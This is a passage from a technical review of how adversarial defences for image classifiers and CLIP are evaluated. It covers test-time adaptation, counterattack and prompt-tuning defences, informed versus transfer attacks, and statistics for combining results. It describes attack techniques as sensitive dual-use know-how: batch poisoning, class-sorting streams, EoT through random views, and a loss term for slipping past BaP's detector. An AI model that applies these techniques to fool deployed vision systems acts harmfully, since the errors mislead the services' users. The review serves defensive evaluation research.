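| FCA, adapted | 54.8% | 45.8% | 92.1% |
| Sample-wise attack | 89.6% | 66.9% | 96.8% |

The mark alone had almost no effect, so the attacker's other images in the batch caused nearly all of these errors.

The evidence that everything else looks normal is weaker. On CIFAR-10-C, the distribution of predicted classes stayed close to that of an unattacked model, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.006 compared with more than 0.03 for FCA. But on two other measures of stealth, changes in prediction entropy and in consistency across altered views, the full attack scored about the same as the attack loss alone. None of these metrics measures accuracy on the unmarked images, which can fall without changing the distribution of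 predictions if errors in different classes cancel out.

CoTTA's weight averaging resisted this attack at first, and only 13.6% of images with the wave pattern received the target label. Success rose to 41.4% when the attacker blurred, cropped and flipped his malicious images before submitting them. The paper suggests that these alterations make the perturbations' effect more consistent, so it builds up in the average instead of cancelling out. The attacker did not account for CoTTA's averaging when computing the perturbations, so this was only a transfer test, and an attack designed for CoTTA might do better.

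### Attacked streams and SAFER

SAFER, the 2026 defence from *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, is meant for streams that contain attacked images. It can be added to Tent or another adaptation method:

1. Make four randomly altered copies of each image, each with at least some blur or low-pass filtering that weakens fine detail.
2. Pass the original and the copies through the network and compare their features across the batch.
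3. Discard the view that agrees least with the others.
4. Combine the remaining predictions, with more weight on views that agree, and let the adaptation method learn from the result.

The next table gives average accuracy on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The attacker perturbed none, half or all of the images.

| Method | None attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
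|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Tent with SAFER, plain average of views | 84.3% | 80.4% | 76.8% |
| Tent with full SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

JPEG compression alone provided most of the improvement. This suggests that the perturbations were fragile, which is common when an attacker computes them on another model and doesn't expect any processing.

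The last column measures accuracy on attacked images. The middle column mixes attacked and untouched images, so it can't show directly whether they affected each other. If they didn't, Tent's accuracy with half the images attacked should be close to the average of the other two columns, which is 56.6%. The measured accuracy is 53.1%, so any effect was small. This is unsurprising, because the attacker computed each perturbation to fool the model on that image, not to poison the update for others. SAFER's results are therefore evidence about attacked images, and provide little evidence of how well it would protect untouched ones from DIA or FCA.

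MedBN gave no protection when every image was attacked, since a median can only resist outliers if most of the batch is clean. By the same average, Tent scored 25.0% with MedBN and 27.8% without it.

These results all come from transfer attacks. In one test on paintings, SAFER's protection collapsed when an informed attacker used expectation over transformation (EoT) with gradients taken through the random alterations.

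### Attacks that change only the order

Sorting the inputs can lower accuracy without changing the pixels further. DENT lost nearly all of its reported advantage under transfer attacks even when batches arrived in natural order. Chen and colleagues then let the attacker collect up to 256 perturbed images and sort them by class before sending them. DENT's accuracy on these perturbed images fell from 59.5% to 50.4%, below the static model's 58.0%.

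DENT's stronger version is vulnerable to sorting because it rewards varied predictions within each batch. A common way to write such an objective is

average entropy of the predictions − entropy of the average prediction,

which the defence minimises. The first term asks for confident predictions and the second for a variety of classes.

Consider what this objective prefers in a batch that contains only dogs:

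| Predictions, all with full confidence | Average entropy | Entropy of the average | Objective | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Half dog, half cat | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 50% |
| Ten classes, equally often | 0 | 2.30 | −2.30 | 10% |

The most accurate predictions get the worst score. In a batch with equal numbers of all ten classes, correct predictions would already reach −2.30, and the balance term would do no harm. The term relies on every batch containing a good mix of classes, and sorting removes that mix. DENT's stronger version gives each image its own scales and shifts, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because the balance term still depends on the whole batch.

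A batch-balance term pushes the model to spread its predictions across classes. This affects images near a decision boundary most, because a small change to the model can move them to another class. Adversarial perturbations leave many images near a boundary. But the term can also cause errors without an attacker, because clean images can arrive in long runs of one class, for example from a camera that films the same animal for an hour.

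## Test-time defences for CLIP and attackers assumed not to know of them

Since late 2024, researchers have proposed several test-time defences for CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text. Most of these defences handle each image separately, so attacks that poison or sort a batch don't apply to them. Their published robustness figures usually come from tests in which the attacker knows CLIP but doesn't know that a defence is running.

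CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns an image into a vector f, called its embedding, and a text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into a vector g of the same length. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and descriptions to give matching pairs similar vectors. To classify an image, the user writes one phrase per class, and CLIP computes

p_c = exp(cos(f, g_c)/0.01) / Σ exp(cos(f, g_k)/0.01),

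where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If the cosine is 0.27 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", the probability of a cat is 88%. An attacker who swaps those two values, a change of only 0.02 each, makes it 88% for a dog.

CLIP is very easy to fool. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured its average accuracy at 63.6% on 16 sets of clean images. Ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255 reduced that to 1.0%.

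Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, point out that most organisations can't afford to train a model like CLIP, so they choose from a few public versions. An attacker can download the same weights and compute gradients on them. The usual remedy is adversarial training. In tests by Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, one such fine-tuning method, TeCoA, raised average robust accuracy from 2.7% to 26.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 61.5% to 40.3%. A test-time defence leaves the public weights unchanged and needs no labelled data, so operators can add it to a model they could not retrain.

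### Counterattacking the image

Xing and colleagues' defence, test-time counterattack (TTC), relies on an effect they call false stability. When they added a little random noise to an image that PGD had attacked, its embedding moved less than a clean image's would. TTC treats this as a sign of an attack:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to each pixel value, and measure how far the embedding moves as a fraction of its length.
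2. If it moves by 20% or more, treat the image as normal and classify it with the noise still added.
3. Otherwise, take two gradient steps on the pixels, staying within 4/255 of the submitted image, to push the embedding as far as possible from where it started.
4. Average the noise and the two later perturbations, with about 87% of the weight on the last, and classify the image with this average added.

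TTC only moves the image away from where the attack left it, because without a label it can't target the true class. Across 16 datasets, this raised average accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points.

Almost everything depends on the check in step 2. The next table shows how the averages changed with the threshold.

| Movement needed to count as normal | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
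|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 61.6% |
| 10% | 18.1% | 61.5% |
| 20% | 39.2% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 44.5% | 47.8% |

At a low threshold, TTC adds only random noise to most attacked images, and random noise alone gave 3.9% robust accuracy. An attacker who could fool CLIP with an image whose embedding moves a normal amount under noise might therefore face almost no defence. PGD on the classification loss does not search for such images.

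### Tuning the text prompt

Robust test-time prompt tuning (R-TPT) leaves the image alone and changes the text. It builds on an earlier method, TPT, which makes many altered views of an image and adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy of the average prediction. Sheng and colleagues split that entropy into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(pᵇ) + average of KL(pᵇ ‖ average prediction).

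Here pᵇ is the prediction for view b, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far that prediction is from the average. Suppose the attacked image gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and an altered view gives "cat" 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each, with an entropy of 0.69. The views' own entropies contribute 0.33 and their disagreement contributes 0.37. TPT tries to lower both, which can pull the good view towards the wrong answer. R-TPT drops the disagreement term:

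1. Make a batch of 64 views from the image with random alterations, and select those with the most confident predictions.
2. Take one gradient step on the prompt, which starts as "a photo of a", to lower the average entropy of the selected views.
3. For every view, measure how similar its embedding is to those of its nearest neighbours among the views.
4. Average all the predictions, giving more weight to views with close neighbours.

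The attacked original image tends to be an outlier among the views, so step 4 gives it little weight. Sheng and colleagues tested the parts separately, using a small version of CLIP and seven-step PGD with a budget of 1.0, presumably on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Version | Eight specialised datasets | ImageNet and four variants |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Prompt tuning alone | 3.6% | 0.7% |
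| Plain average of views, no tuning | 41.3% | 29.5% |
| Average of views with tuning | 44.3% | 34.2% |
| Full R-TPT | 45.8% | 35.4% |

Altering the image and averaging the results provides nearly all of the robustness. The test-time update adds only a few points and does almost nothing by itself. Averaging also rivals TTC. When Xing and colleagues averaged CLIP's predictions over nine flipped and cropped views, robust accuracy was 33.3%, though it varied a lot between runs.

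One of the eight specialised datasets also seems to contain a mistake. On photographs of aircraft, every method has the same accuracy with and without the attack, including undefended CLIP at 15.7%. The attacked images for this set were probably unperturbed, since Xing and colleagues reduced CLIP's accuracy to 0.0% on a similar set. Without this set, the averages are 0.5% for undefended CLIP and 49.9% for R-TPT, so the mistake makes R-TPT's gain look slightly smaller than it was.

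### Other defences of the same kind

*TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tunes prompts for both encoders. Its update lowers entropy and moves the mean and variance of the image features towards values computed in advance from clean and attacked ImageNet pictures. *SS-TPT* (2026) follows R-TPT but rates the quality of each view and uses the ratings in both the update and the final prediction. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) uses several views of the image to guide TTC's counterattack.

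Other defences correct the embedding instead of the pixels. They average the embeddings of several noisy copies of the image, then move the original embedding towards that average and past it. One of them, DefendCLIP, uses drift gating to decide when to intervene. According to *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026), DefendCLIP measures how far the embedding drifts under weak noise and under strong noise, and applies a fixed correction if the relative increase in drift is above a threshold.

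ReACT-CLIP uses the same measurement to set the strength of the correction. If the drift is 0.1 under weak noise and 0.3 under strong noise, the relative increase is r = 2. The correction then uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 + 0.042r, which is 0.114 in this example. Malik and colleagues fitted this formula to images attacked with ten-step PGD. To decide whether to correct an image at all, they also check how much the predicted probabilities change when they alter the image slightly.

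Backdoor as Probe (BaP) edits one layer of the image encoder. A backdoor is normally a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, but here the defender plants it. He finds a direction t in which attacks tend to shift the layer's input and clean images barely vary. He then changes the layer's weights from W to

W + y tᵀ/‖t‖²,

so that any activity along t also produces a signal along a chosen direction y. With the published settings, the edit multiplies the activity by 8. If the signal exceeds 1.93, a level that only 5% of clean calibration images reached, BaP treats the image as attacked. It takes two steps on the pixels to push the embedding away from where it started, as TTC does, and one step to pull the features back towards those of clean images.

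Skipping this correction for apparently normal images saves time. BaP took an average of 31 milliseconds per image, compared with 34 for TTC, 176 for R-TPT and 3 for CLIP alone.

### Attacks computed on undefended CLIP

Researchers usually test these defences by running PGD on undefended CLIP and passing the resulting images to the defence. This is a transfer attack with the base model as surrogate, however many PGD steps it uses. Xing and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the weights and gradients but doesn't know what the user does at test time. Malik and colleagues likewise state that their attacker does not observe the defence's correction.

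The comparison in *Backdoor as Probe* gives typical results for three versions of CLIP on ImageNet, each attacked with ten steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 1/255.

| CLIP version | Undefended | TTC | R-TPT | BaP | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 0.2% | 24.6% | 30.2% | 43.6% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0% | 27.8% | 51.0% | 39.6% | 63.9% | 40.9% |
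| ViT-L/14 | 0.6% | 35.8% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 68.1% | 54.7% |

These figures include a re-evaluation of TTC and R-TPT by other researchers, who were presenting a competing defence. On the same 16 datasets, with the same budget and number of steps, TTC's average robust accuracy was between 24.5% and 30.9%, depending on the version of CLIP, compared with the 39.2% that Xing and colleagues originally reported.

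TTC did far worse under AutoAttack, a stronger attack than PGD. With the budget raised to 4/255, Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracies for TTC of 1.2% to 14.7% under PGD, depending on the type of image, and 0.0% to 0.6% under AutoAttack. R-TPT did much better, with 26.7% to 46.4% under PGD and 23.2% to 42.8% under AutoAttack. Xing and colleagues had reported 20.6% for TTC under PGD at this budget, but they had raised the number of counterattack steps from two to five. If Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept two steps, their test would have put TTC at a disadvantage.

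That adjustment effectively assumes that the defender knows the attacker's budget, while the attacker in Xing and colleagues' test doesn't know about the defence. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the number of steps is hard to choose if the attack strength is unknown. With five steps, TTC's clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 49.4% to 34.0%.

Sheng and colleagues' results also suggest that these attacks are badly matched to the defences. They tried several search methods on photographs of flowers. FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, was the weakest against undefended CLIP but the strongest against R-TPT.

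| Attack | Undefended CLIP | R-TPT |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.4% | 54.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.8% | 51.6% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 51.9% |
| FGSM | 4.8% | 49.2% |

FGSM was also the most effective attack against R-TPT on a set of texture images. Attacks that search harder on undefended CLIP seem to produce perturbations that depend on CLIP's exact response to the submitted image, and these easily lose their effect when R-TPT alters the image. DeepFool's perturbations transferred worst, which is unsurprising because it looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.

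ReACT-CLIP's main result raises a similar doubt. Malik and colleagues report an average robust accuracy of about 60% at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does and many more, so a good attack should do more damage as the budget grows. PGD on undefended CLIP may instead use the extra budget to push the embedding further in a direction that the defence can detect and reverse. Malik and colleagues also fitted the correction formula to PGD at these same budgets.

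Attacks that transfer well can also be effective without any knowledge of the defence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder to describe pictures, against two attacks that other researchers had developed for closed commercial models. The budget was 16/255. A language model rated how closely each caption matched the original, on a scale where the undefended model scores 100 on clean images.

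| Defence | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 19.1 |
| TTC | 23.8 | 20.0 |
| BaP | 24.6 | 23.6 |

Neither defence restored more than a few points. This shows that a defence gains little from the attacker not knowing about it when his perturbations survive changes to the model. The test used only 100 images and a large budget, and captioning differs from classification, so the same attacks might not defeat the defences on ImageNet.

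### The argument over secrecy

Sheng and colleagues argue that their protocol is the realistic one because attackers work from open-source models and don't know what algorithm the victim has added. This is plausible for some attacks. Someone who wants to fool many services at once might prepare images on a popular version of CLIP and never learn which services run a defence. The 60.0% result on ImageNet is useful to an operator worried about such images.

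Testing against an attacker who doesn't know of the defence is less useful as a measure of robustness, because the result combines how many adversarial examples the defence removed with how much the attack was weakened by the attacker's ignorance of the model. The second effect can be very large even for a model that does nothing at test time. Sheng and colleagues report two results for the same TeCoA model, with the same attack budget of 4.0 and the same clean accuracy of 33.4%. Its robust accuracy is 13.1% in one comparison and 32.2% in the other. The first attack probably used TeCoA's own weights, while the second used images computed on the original CLIP. If so, hiding which weights were in use raised robust accuracy by 19 points, more than the 13.1% that remained when the attacker had them.

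This makes many published comparisons unfair. Xing and colleagues list TTC's 39.2% beside TeCoA's 26.5%, but the attacker has gradients for everything TeCoA does and for only part of what TTC does. A fair comparison would either let the attacker see both defences in full or hide both. Undefended CLIP is also a poor baseline for a defence hidden from the attacker, since even a simple hidden defence can score well. In Sheng and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, averaging over altered views without the attacker's knowledge scored 40.1%, against 47.7% for R-TPT.

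It may also be hard to keep attackers from learning of the defence. If operators choose from a few public models because they can't build their own, many will also choose from a few published defences. The code for TTC, R-TPT and ReACT-CLIP is public, so an attacker could run all three and look for a single perturbation that defeats them all. An attacker could also submit candidate images to the service and keep those that work, without identifying the defence.

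None of this shows that the defences would fail against an attacker who knew about them. R-TPT's accuracy might fall only slightly, but only a test with such an attacker can show whether it does.

### Tests with an informed attacker

The next table compares what the attacker knew in three of these evaluations. The TTC figures are averages over 16 datasets, and the others are for ImageNet.

| Defence and attack | Attacker knows | Test-time step attacked | Undefended CLIP | Defence, uninformed attacker | Defence, informed attacker |
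|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, 10 steps at 1/255 | CLIP's weights | Described but not run | 2.7% | 39.2% | – |
| TTC, 10 steps at 4/255 | CLIP's weights | Described but not run | 0.1% | 20.6% | – |
| R-TPT, 7 steps at 1.0 | CLIP's weights | No | 0.1% | 47.7% | – |
| BaP, 10 steps at 1/255 | Edited weights and detector | Detector only | 0.0% | 39.6% | 27.2% |

Xing and colleagues cite the earlier finding by Croce and colleagues that informed attacks can get around test-time defences, and they write out such an attack on TTC in an appendix. It replaces the counterattack with a single step and maximises

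L(f(x + δ₀ + η∇‖f(x + δ₀) − f(x)‖), y),

where δ₀ is TTC's random noise, η is the step size and L is the classification loss. They accept that this attack may break the defence, but they give no results for it. The calculation is well within reach. TTC normally takes only two steps, whereas evaluators have differentiated through purifiers with hundreds. A full test would also average over δ₀ and try to make attacked images pass the movement check, which the formula leaves out.

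The BaP evaluation did include an informed attack. The attacker maximises

classification loss − β × (the amount by which the detector's signal exceeds 1.93).

The second term encourages images that the detector misses, and β sets its importance.

| β | Undefended CLIP | BaP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 39.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 27.2% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 34.7% |

Accuracy fell by 12.4 points at the best setting. At β = 1, the attacker gave up too much of the classification loss to stay hidden, and even undefended CLIP classified some images correctly.

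BaP's true robust accuracy is probably lower than 27.2%. The attack ran for only ten steps, and each figure uses the same β for every image. An informed attacker could try all four versions of each image on their own copy and submit whichever works. More importantly, the attack leaves out what happens to images that the detector catches. The two steps that push the embedding away from its starting point account for most of BaP's benefit. Without them, its average robust accuracy over the 16 datasets fell from 52.3% to 22.3%. These steps closely resemble TTC's counterattack, so the attack that Xing and colleagues described but didn't run would be a natural test for BaP as well.

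The obvious attack on R-TPT would average gradients over many randomly altered views (EoT) to find perturbations that survive the alterations. It could ignore the prompt update at first, because the update contributes little of the robustness. It could also use fewer views than the defence. On a dataset of human actions, R-TPT scored 41.0% with 64 views and 40.0% with 16, which suggests that 16 would be a good approximation. If a perturbation makes CLIP misclassify most of the views, they will resemble one another, and R-TPT's weighting will favour the wrong answer.

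An attack of this kind has already defeated SAFER's similar weighting of altered views, but SAFER runs on other models, so the result may not carry over to R-TPT. The original paper on ATAC, another CLIP defence, included tailored attacks, so papers on other defences could too.

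## How to turn attack results into a verdict

An evaluation usually gives a defence several different accuracies, because each attack breaks different images. To reach a verdict, the evaluator has to combine them into one figure, do the same for a static model, and decide whether the difference between the two figures is larger than the likely errors.

### The defence against its own static model

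The most informative comparison is between the full defence and the static model it is built on, with the same images and the same budget. For the nine defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested, it looks like this:

| Defence | Original claim too high by | Difference from its static model | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AID-Purifier | 8.9 points | −5.5 points | 40× |
| Hedge Defense | 4.7 | −2.0 | 46× |
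| SODEF | 5.6 | −1.7 | 2× |
| Purifier by Mao and colleagues | 5.4 | −1.0 | 407× |
| Anti-Adversaries | 12.6 | 0.0 | 8× |
| Purifier by Shi and colleagues | 47.3 | +3.7 | 518× |
| ATLD | 52.5 | +4.9 | 4× |
| Closed-loop control | 44.4 | +5.6 | 59× |
| Purifier by Yoon and colleagues | 36.0 | +33.7 | 176× |

All nine claims were too high, and four defences scored below their own static models. The four defences that scored above their static models all started with almost no robustness (7.7% for ATLD and 0.0% for the other three), which makes a gain easy to achieve.

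A defence with a weak base model should also be compared with the best static model an operator could use instead. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists 75 CIFAR-10 models built for robustness, and the weakest has 41.44% robust accuracy. Yoon and colleagues' purifier scored 33.7% at the same budget and takes 176 times as long as its base model.

The measured accuracies of the defence and the static model under attack are both upper bounds, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a bound on the true difference. In practice, the error usually favours the defence, because standard attacks work well on static models. In one of Kulkarni and Weng's tests, going from AutoAttack to a set of nine attacks lowered the static model's score from 56.17% to 56.12% and their defence's score from 60.26% to 57.46%. The defence's gain was 4.09 percentage points with AutoAttack,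 about three times the 1.34 points measured with the nine attacks.

### Recommendations and warning signs

Croce and colleagues end their study with six recommendations:

1. Transfer perturbations from the static model and from other surrogates, including high-loss perturbations that failed to fool the surrogate.
2. Check with attacks that need no gradients, such as Square and RayS, that the defence beats its static model.
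3. Run strong gradient attacks on the full defence. They found APGD with several losses and restarts reliable in most cases.
4. If gradients vanish or don't exist, try several approximations for the backward pass.
5. If the defence is random, average over its randomness or fix the seed at each attack step.
6. Design an attack for this particular defence, and expect it to be stronger than attacks that ignore the defence.

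No single item is enough, since the most effective attack differed from one defence to the next.

Following the last recommendation also tests the evaluation itself. An informed attacker can always submit the perturbation that an uninformed one would have used, so knowledge can't make the best available attack weaker. If an informed attack does worse than an uninformed one, its search has failed. Croce and colleagues point out that the original tests of AID-Purifier and of Mao and colleagues' purifier both had this problem. They also cite Carlini and colleagues' earlier warning that an evaluation may be flawed if a single-step attack does more damage than one with many steps.

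Other signs follow from the same reasoning. An attacker with more options, more attempts or a larger budget should do at least as much damage as one with less. The table lists results that broke this rule or came close. The percentages are Kulkarni and Weng's measurements on one base model with about 52.5% robust accuracy.

| Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|
| An informed attack is weaker than an uninformed one | Hedge Defense scored 64.9% under direct AutoAttack and 52.7% under transferred APGD |
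| A label-only attack beats gradient attacks | Anti-Adversaries scored 60.1% under RayS and 75.5% under AutoAttack |
| Extra steps and restarts still lower the score sharply | SODEF fell from 64.1% to 55.1% under a longer AutoAttack |
| One step beats many | Single-step attacks on the purifier by Shi and colleagues |
| A larger budget does no extra damage | ReACT-CLIP, from 1/255 to 16/255 |

These signs reveal a poor attack, which is a reason to distrust a high score, but they don't show what the true score is. Their absence is only weak evidence of a good attack, because an attack can show none of them and still miss many adversarial examples.

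### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose a defence classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly under one attack and 590 under another. Reporting the lower score, 59.0%, would ignore the images the defence misclassified only under the first attack.

| | Images |
|---|---|
| Broken by both attacks | 370 |
| Broken only by the first | 30 |
| Broken only by the second | 40 |
| Correct under both | 560 |

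Image-wise worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the defence classifies it correctly under every attack. With n images, it is

(1/n) Σᵢ minₐ cᵢₐ,

where cᵢₐ is 1 if image i is correct under attack a, and 0 otherwise. In this example it is 56.0%. The two separate scores don't determine this number. If the second attack had broken every image that the first did, 590 would have survived, and if the attacks had broken entirely different images, only 190 would have.

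Combining attack results can reverse a verdict. SODEF scored at least 52.94% under each of Kulkarni and Weng's nine attacks, so it appeared to improve on a base model whose worst-case accuracy was 51.01%. But SODEF's own worst-case accuracy was 50.67%, slightly below the base model's. The evaluator should compute the static model's score in the same way, or the defence will be at a disadvantage.

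For a defence that adapts on batches, the evaluator still has to rerun the defence on the chosen perturbations together.

### The trap with random defences

Each attack in the combination also gives a randomised defence another chance to make a mistake. If the defence classifies an image correctly 95% of the time, the chance that it does so in all ten independent trials is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the score falls even if all ten attacks submit the same image.

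| Correct on one trial | Correct on all ten |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 80% | 11% |

Repeating an attack does not lower the measured accuracy of a static model with no randomness, but it can lower the worst-case accuracy of a randomised defence. Taking the worst case over ten attacks can therefore make the defence look worse than its base model even when it is more accurate on any single attempt.

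For each image, the evaluator can run the defence many times on every candidate perturbation, keep the one with the highest failure rate, and then score it on new random draws. Using the same draws to choose and score would favour perturbations that had succeeded by luck. If the real attacker can resubmit an image, the chance that the defence survives several attempts is also worth reporting separately.

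To measure the effect of repetition, the evaluator can submit each clean image as many times as there are attacks and count it as correct only if every answer is right. Any drop from ordinary clean accuracy comes from resampling alone. Resampling may lower accuracy more on attacked images, because they tend to lie closer to the decision boundary.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

When accuracy is measured on n randomly chosen images, its standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the measured accuracy. For an accuracy of 59% on 1,000 images, this is 1.56 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±3 points. A different sample of images could easily have given 57% or 61%.

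A paired comparison of a defence with its static model uses only the images on which their results differ. If b of n images are classified correctly only with the defence and c only with the static model, the gain is (b − c)/n and its standard error is approximately √(b + c)/n. Treating the two scores as independent tends to overstate the margin of error, because both models are tested on the same images and a hard image tends to be hard for both. For example, if the defence classifies 605 of 1,000 images correctly and the static model 590, assuming independence gives a gain of 1.5 points with a margin of ±4.3.

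| Comparison | Only defence correct | Only static model correct | Gain and 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | – | – | 1.5 ± 4.3 points |
| Paired, models mostly agree | 25 | 10 | 1.5 ± 1.2 points |
| Paired, models often disagree | 115 | 100 | 1.5 ± 2.9 points |

Pairing helps most when the defence changes few predictions, as a small update usually does. The same total gain can be convincing or unconvincing depending on b + c, so a paper should report both b and c.

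By this standard, the claim that all four defences are weaker than their base models is less certain than the claim that none of them is better. Croce and colleagues tested SODEF, Hedge Defense and AID-Purifier on 1,000 images. Of these three, only AID-Purifier has a deficit (5.5 points) larger than the unpaired margin of about 4.4. Hedge Defense's score under the attack on its shortened copy is reported as 61.1% ± 0.14, but that spread presumably describes variation between random runs on the same images, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from testing only 1,000 images.

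The formulas also assume that each image is an independent observation. If a defence adapts on batches of 128, the predictions for all the images in a batch depend on the same update, so one bad update can cause many errors at once. A test on eight batches may therefore give a less precise estimate than 1,024 independent images would. The evaluator can check this by comparing the gain across batches and, if the defence retrains, by repeating the training.

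### A small gain that survived nine attacks

Interpretability-Guided Defense, Kulkarni and Weng's two-pass method of suppressing unimportant neurons, takes only about twice as long as its base model. The nine attacks in their combined test were:

- AutoAttack, RayS, and APGD with EoT over 20 draws, all run on the full defence.
- APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the margin loss, a targeted APGD, AutoAttack, RayS, and APGD with EoT, all computed on the base model and transferred.

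The evaluation covered 11 base models and two ways of ranking their neurons. One measures how much a class's score changes when a neuron is removed, and the other uses CLIP to match neurons to class names. All 22 combinations improved on the base model in the worst case, by between 0.56 and 3.00 points. Most tests used 10,000 images, but the ImageNet tests used 5,000. The smallest gain is 28 images, well within the margin of error for an unpaired comparison, but chance alone would be unlikely to favour the defence every time. The 22 results share test images and base models, so they aren't independent.

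The quality of the attacks is a bigger concern. On one of the base models, the gain from the CLIP-based ranking shrank as the evaluation became more demanding:

| Evaluation | Base model | With the defence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 52.50% | 54.81% | 2.31 points |
| AutoAttack with more steps and restarts | 52.45% | 53.87% | 1.42 |
| Worst case over nine attacks | 52.45% | 53.36% | 0.91 |

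Some of the last drop may come from resampling, because the defence adds random noise to the image before the first pass. But the direct attacks were also weaker than a transferred attack, which is a warning sign. On this model, APGD with EoT left 55.59% accuracy when run on the full defence, while the transferred margin-loss attack left 54.11%. RayS barely worked on the full defence, leaving 85.00% when clean accuracy was 85.11%, although it reduced the base model to 59.94%. RayS relies on the same image getting the same label every time, so the noise probably disrupted its search.

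Kulkarni and Weng offer evidence that gradients through the defence are usable. The loss surface looks smooth, accuracy falls to 0.71% when the perturbation budget rises to 32/255, and more attack steps have the same diminishing effect as on the base model. These checks make a large hidden weakness less likely, but they can't confirm a one-point gain.

The gain disappears without the noise, and the six transferred attacks did not account for that noise. On a model trained with AWP, worst-case accuracy was 56.12% for the base model, 56.14% with noise alone, and 56.15% with noise and randomly chosen neurons. It rose only when noise was combined with a real ranking of the neurons, to 57.46% and 57.88%. An attacker could add the noise to the base model and average over many draws when computing perturbations, so that they reliably fool the first pass. Suppressing neurons no longer helps if the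 first guess is wrong, so this attack might remove much of the remaining gain.

The 57.88% also conflicts with another of their results. The transferred margin-loss attack alone left 57.32% for the same defence and base model, and a worst case that includes this attack can't be higher. If the 57.32% is correct, the gain is at most 1.20 points, not 1.76. The fairest verdict is that the defence may add about one point of robustness to these CIFAR-10 models, but nobody has yet shown that this gain would survive an attack aimed at the noise.

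### When adaptation ends before the attack

Standard attacks can be appropriate for a method that adapts after deployment. In *Learning Robustness at Test-Time from a Non-Robust Teacher*, Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) fine-tune an ordinary pretrained model on unlabelled images from its new environment, then attack the resulting model on separate images. The model no longer changes during the attack, so it can be tested with PGD and AutoAttack like any static model.

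Their method, TgRA, uses two copies of the pretrained model. The teacher g only updates its normalisation statistics. The student f learns to minimise

KL(g(x) ‖ f(x)) + β · max over x′ of KL(g(x) ‖ f(x′)),

where x′ is any perturbed version of x within the budget, and KL measures how far the student's prediction is from the teacher's. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images, and the second asks the student to give the same answer under attack. The comparison method, TRADES-U, replaces g(x) in the second term with the student's own clean prediction f(x). A student that gives every image the same prediction would make that term zero, so a large β can reward a useless model. When Bianchettin and colleagues raised β from 6 to 12, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79.1% to 66.7% with TRADES-U but only from 88.2% to 87.9% with TgRA.

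The next table shows accuracy on undistorted images with β = 6 and a budget of 8/255. PGN is another gradient attack.

| Method and adaptation images | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGN | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TgRA, CIFAR-10 training set | 88.2% | 46.4% | 54.8% | 53.2% |
| TRADES-U, CIFAR-10 training set | 79.1% | 45.5% | 49.7% | 46.9% |
| TgRA, half the test set | 73.5% | 28.5% | – | – |
| TRADES-U, half the test set | 66.4% | 13.7% | – | – |

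The tables omit the most important comparison, the model's score before adaptation. RobustBench lists a similar, normally trained network at 0.00% robust accuracy, so the improvement is probably large. Its exact size is uncertain because Bianchettin and colleagues report each attack separately and give no worst-case or AutoAttack result. On three adversarially trained static models, Kulkarni and Weng found that accuracy was 2.7 to 4.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under APGD with cross-entropy. A similar gap would reduce TgRA's 46.4% to about 42% to 44%.

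The first two rows also overstate what the method can do with unlabelled data. The pretrained model had already learned from the labelled CIFAR-10 training images, so the teacher's predictions on them were probably close to the true labels. The test images are a more realistic source of unlabelled data. With half of them, TgRA's accuracy under PGD fell by 17.9 points. Bianchettin and colleagues attribute the decline to the smaller amount of data, but the teacher's predictions were probably also less accurate on images it had not seen.

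They compare this version with adversarial fine-tuning that uses true labels, and TgRA scores higher. But its scores in that comparison match those for β = 12, its best setting, while the supervised TRADES and MART baselines used β = 6. DKL, the strongest supervised method, has a different setting.

| Image corruption | DKL, with labels | TgRA, β = 12 | TgRA, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 32.3% | 28.5% |
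| Mild | 19.2% | 25.6% | 21.8% |
| Stronger | 16.2% | 20.3% | 16.3% |

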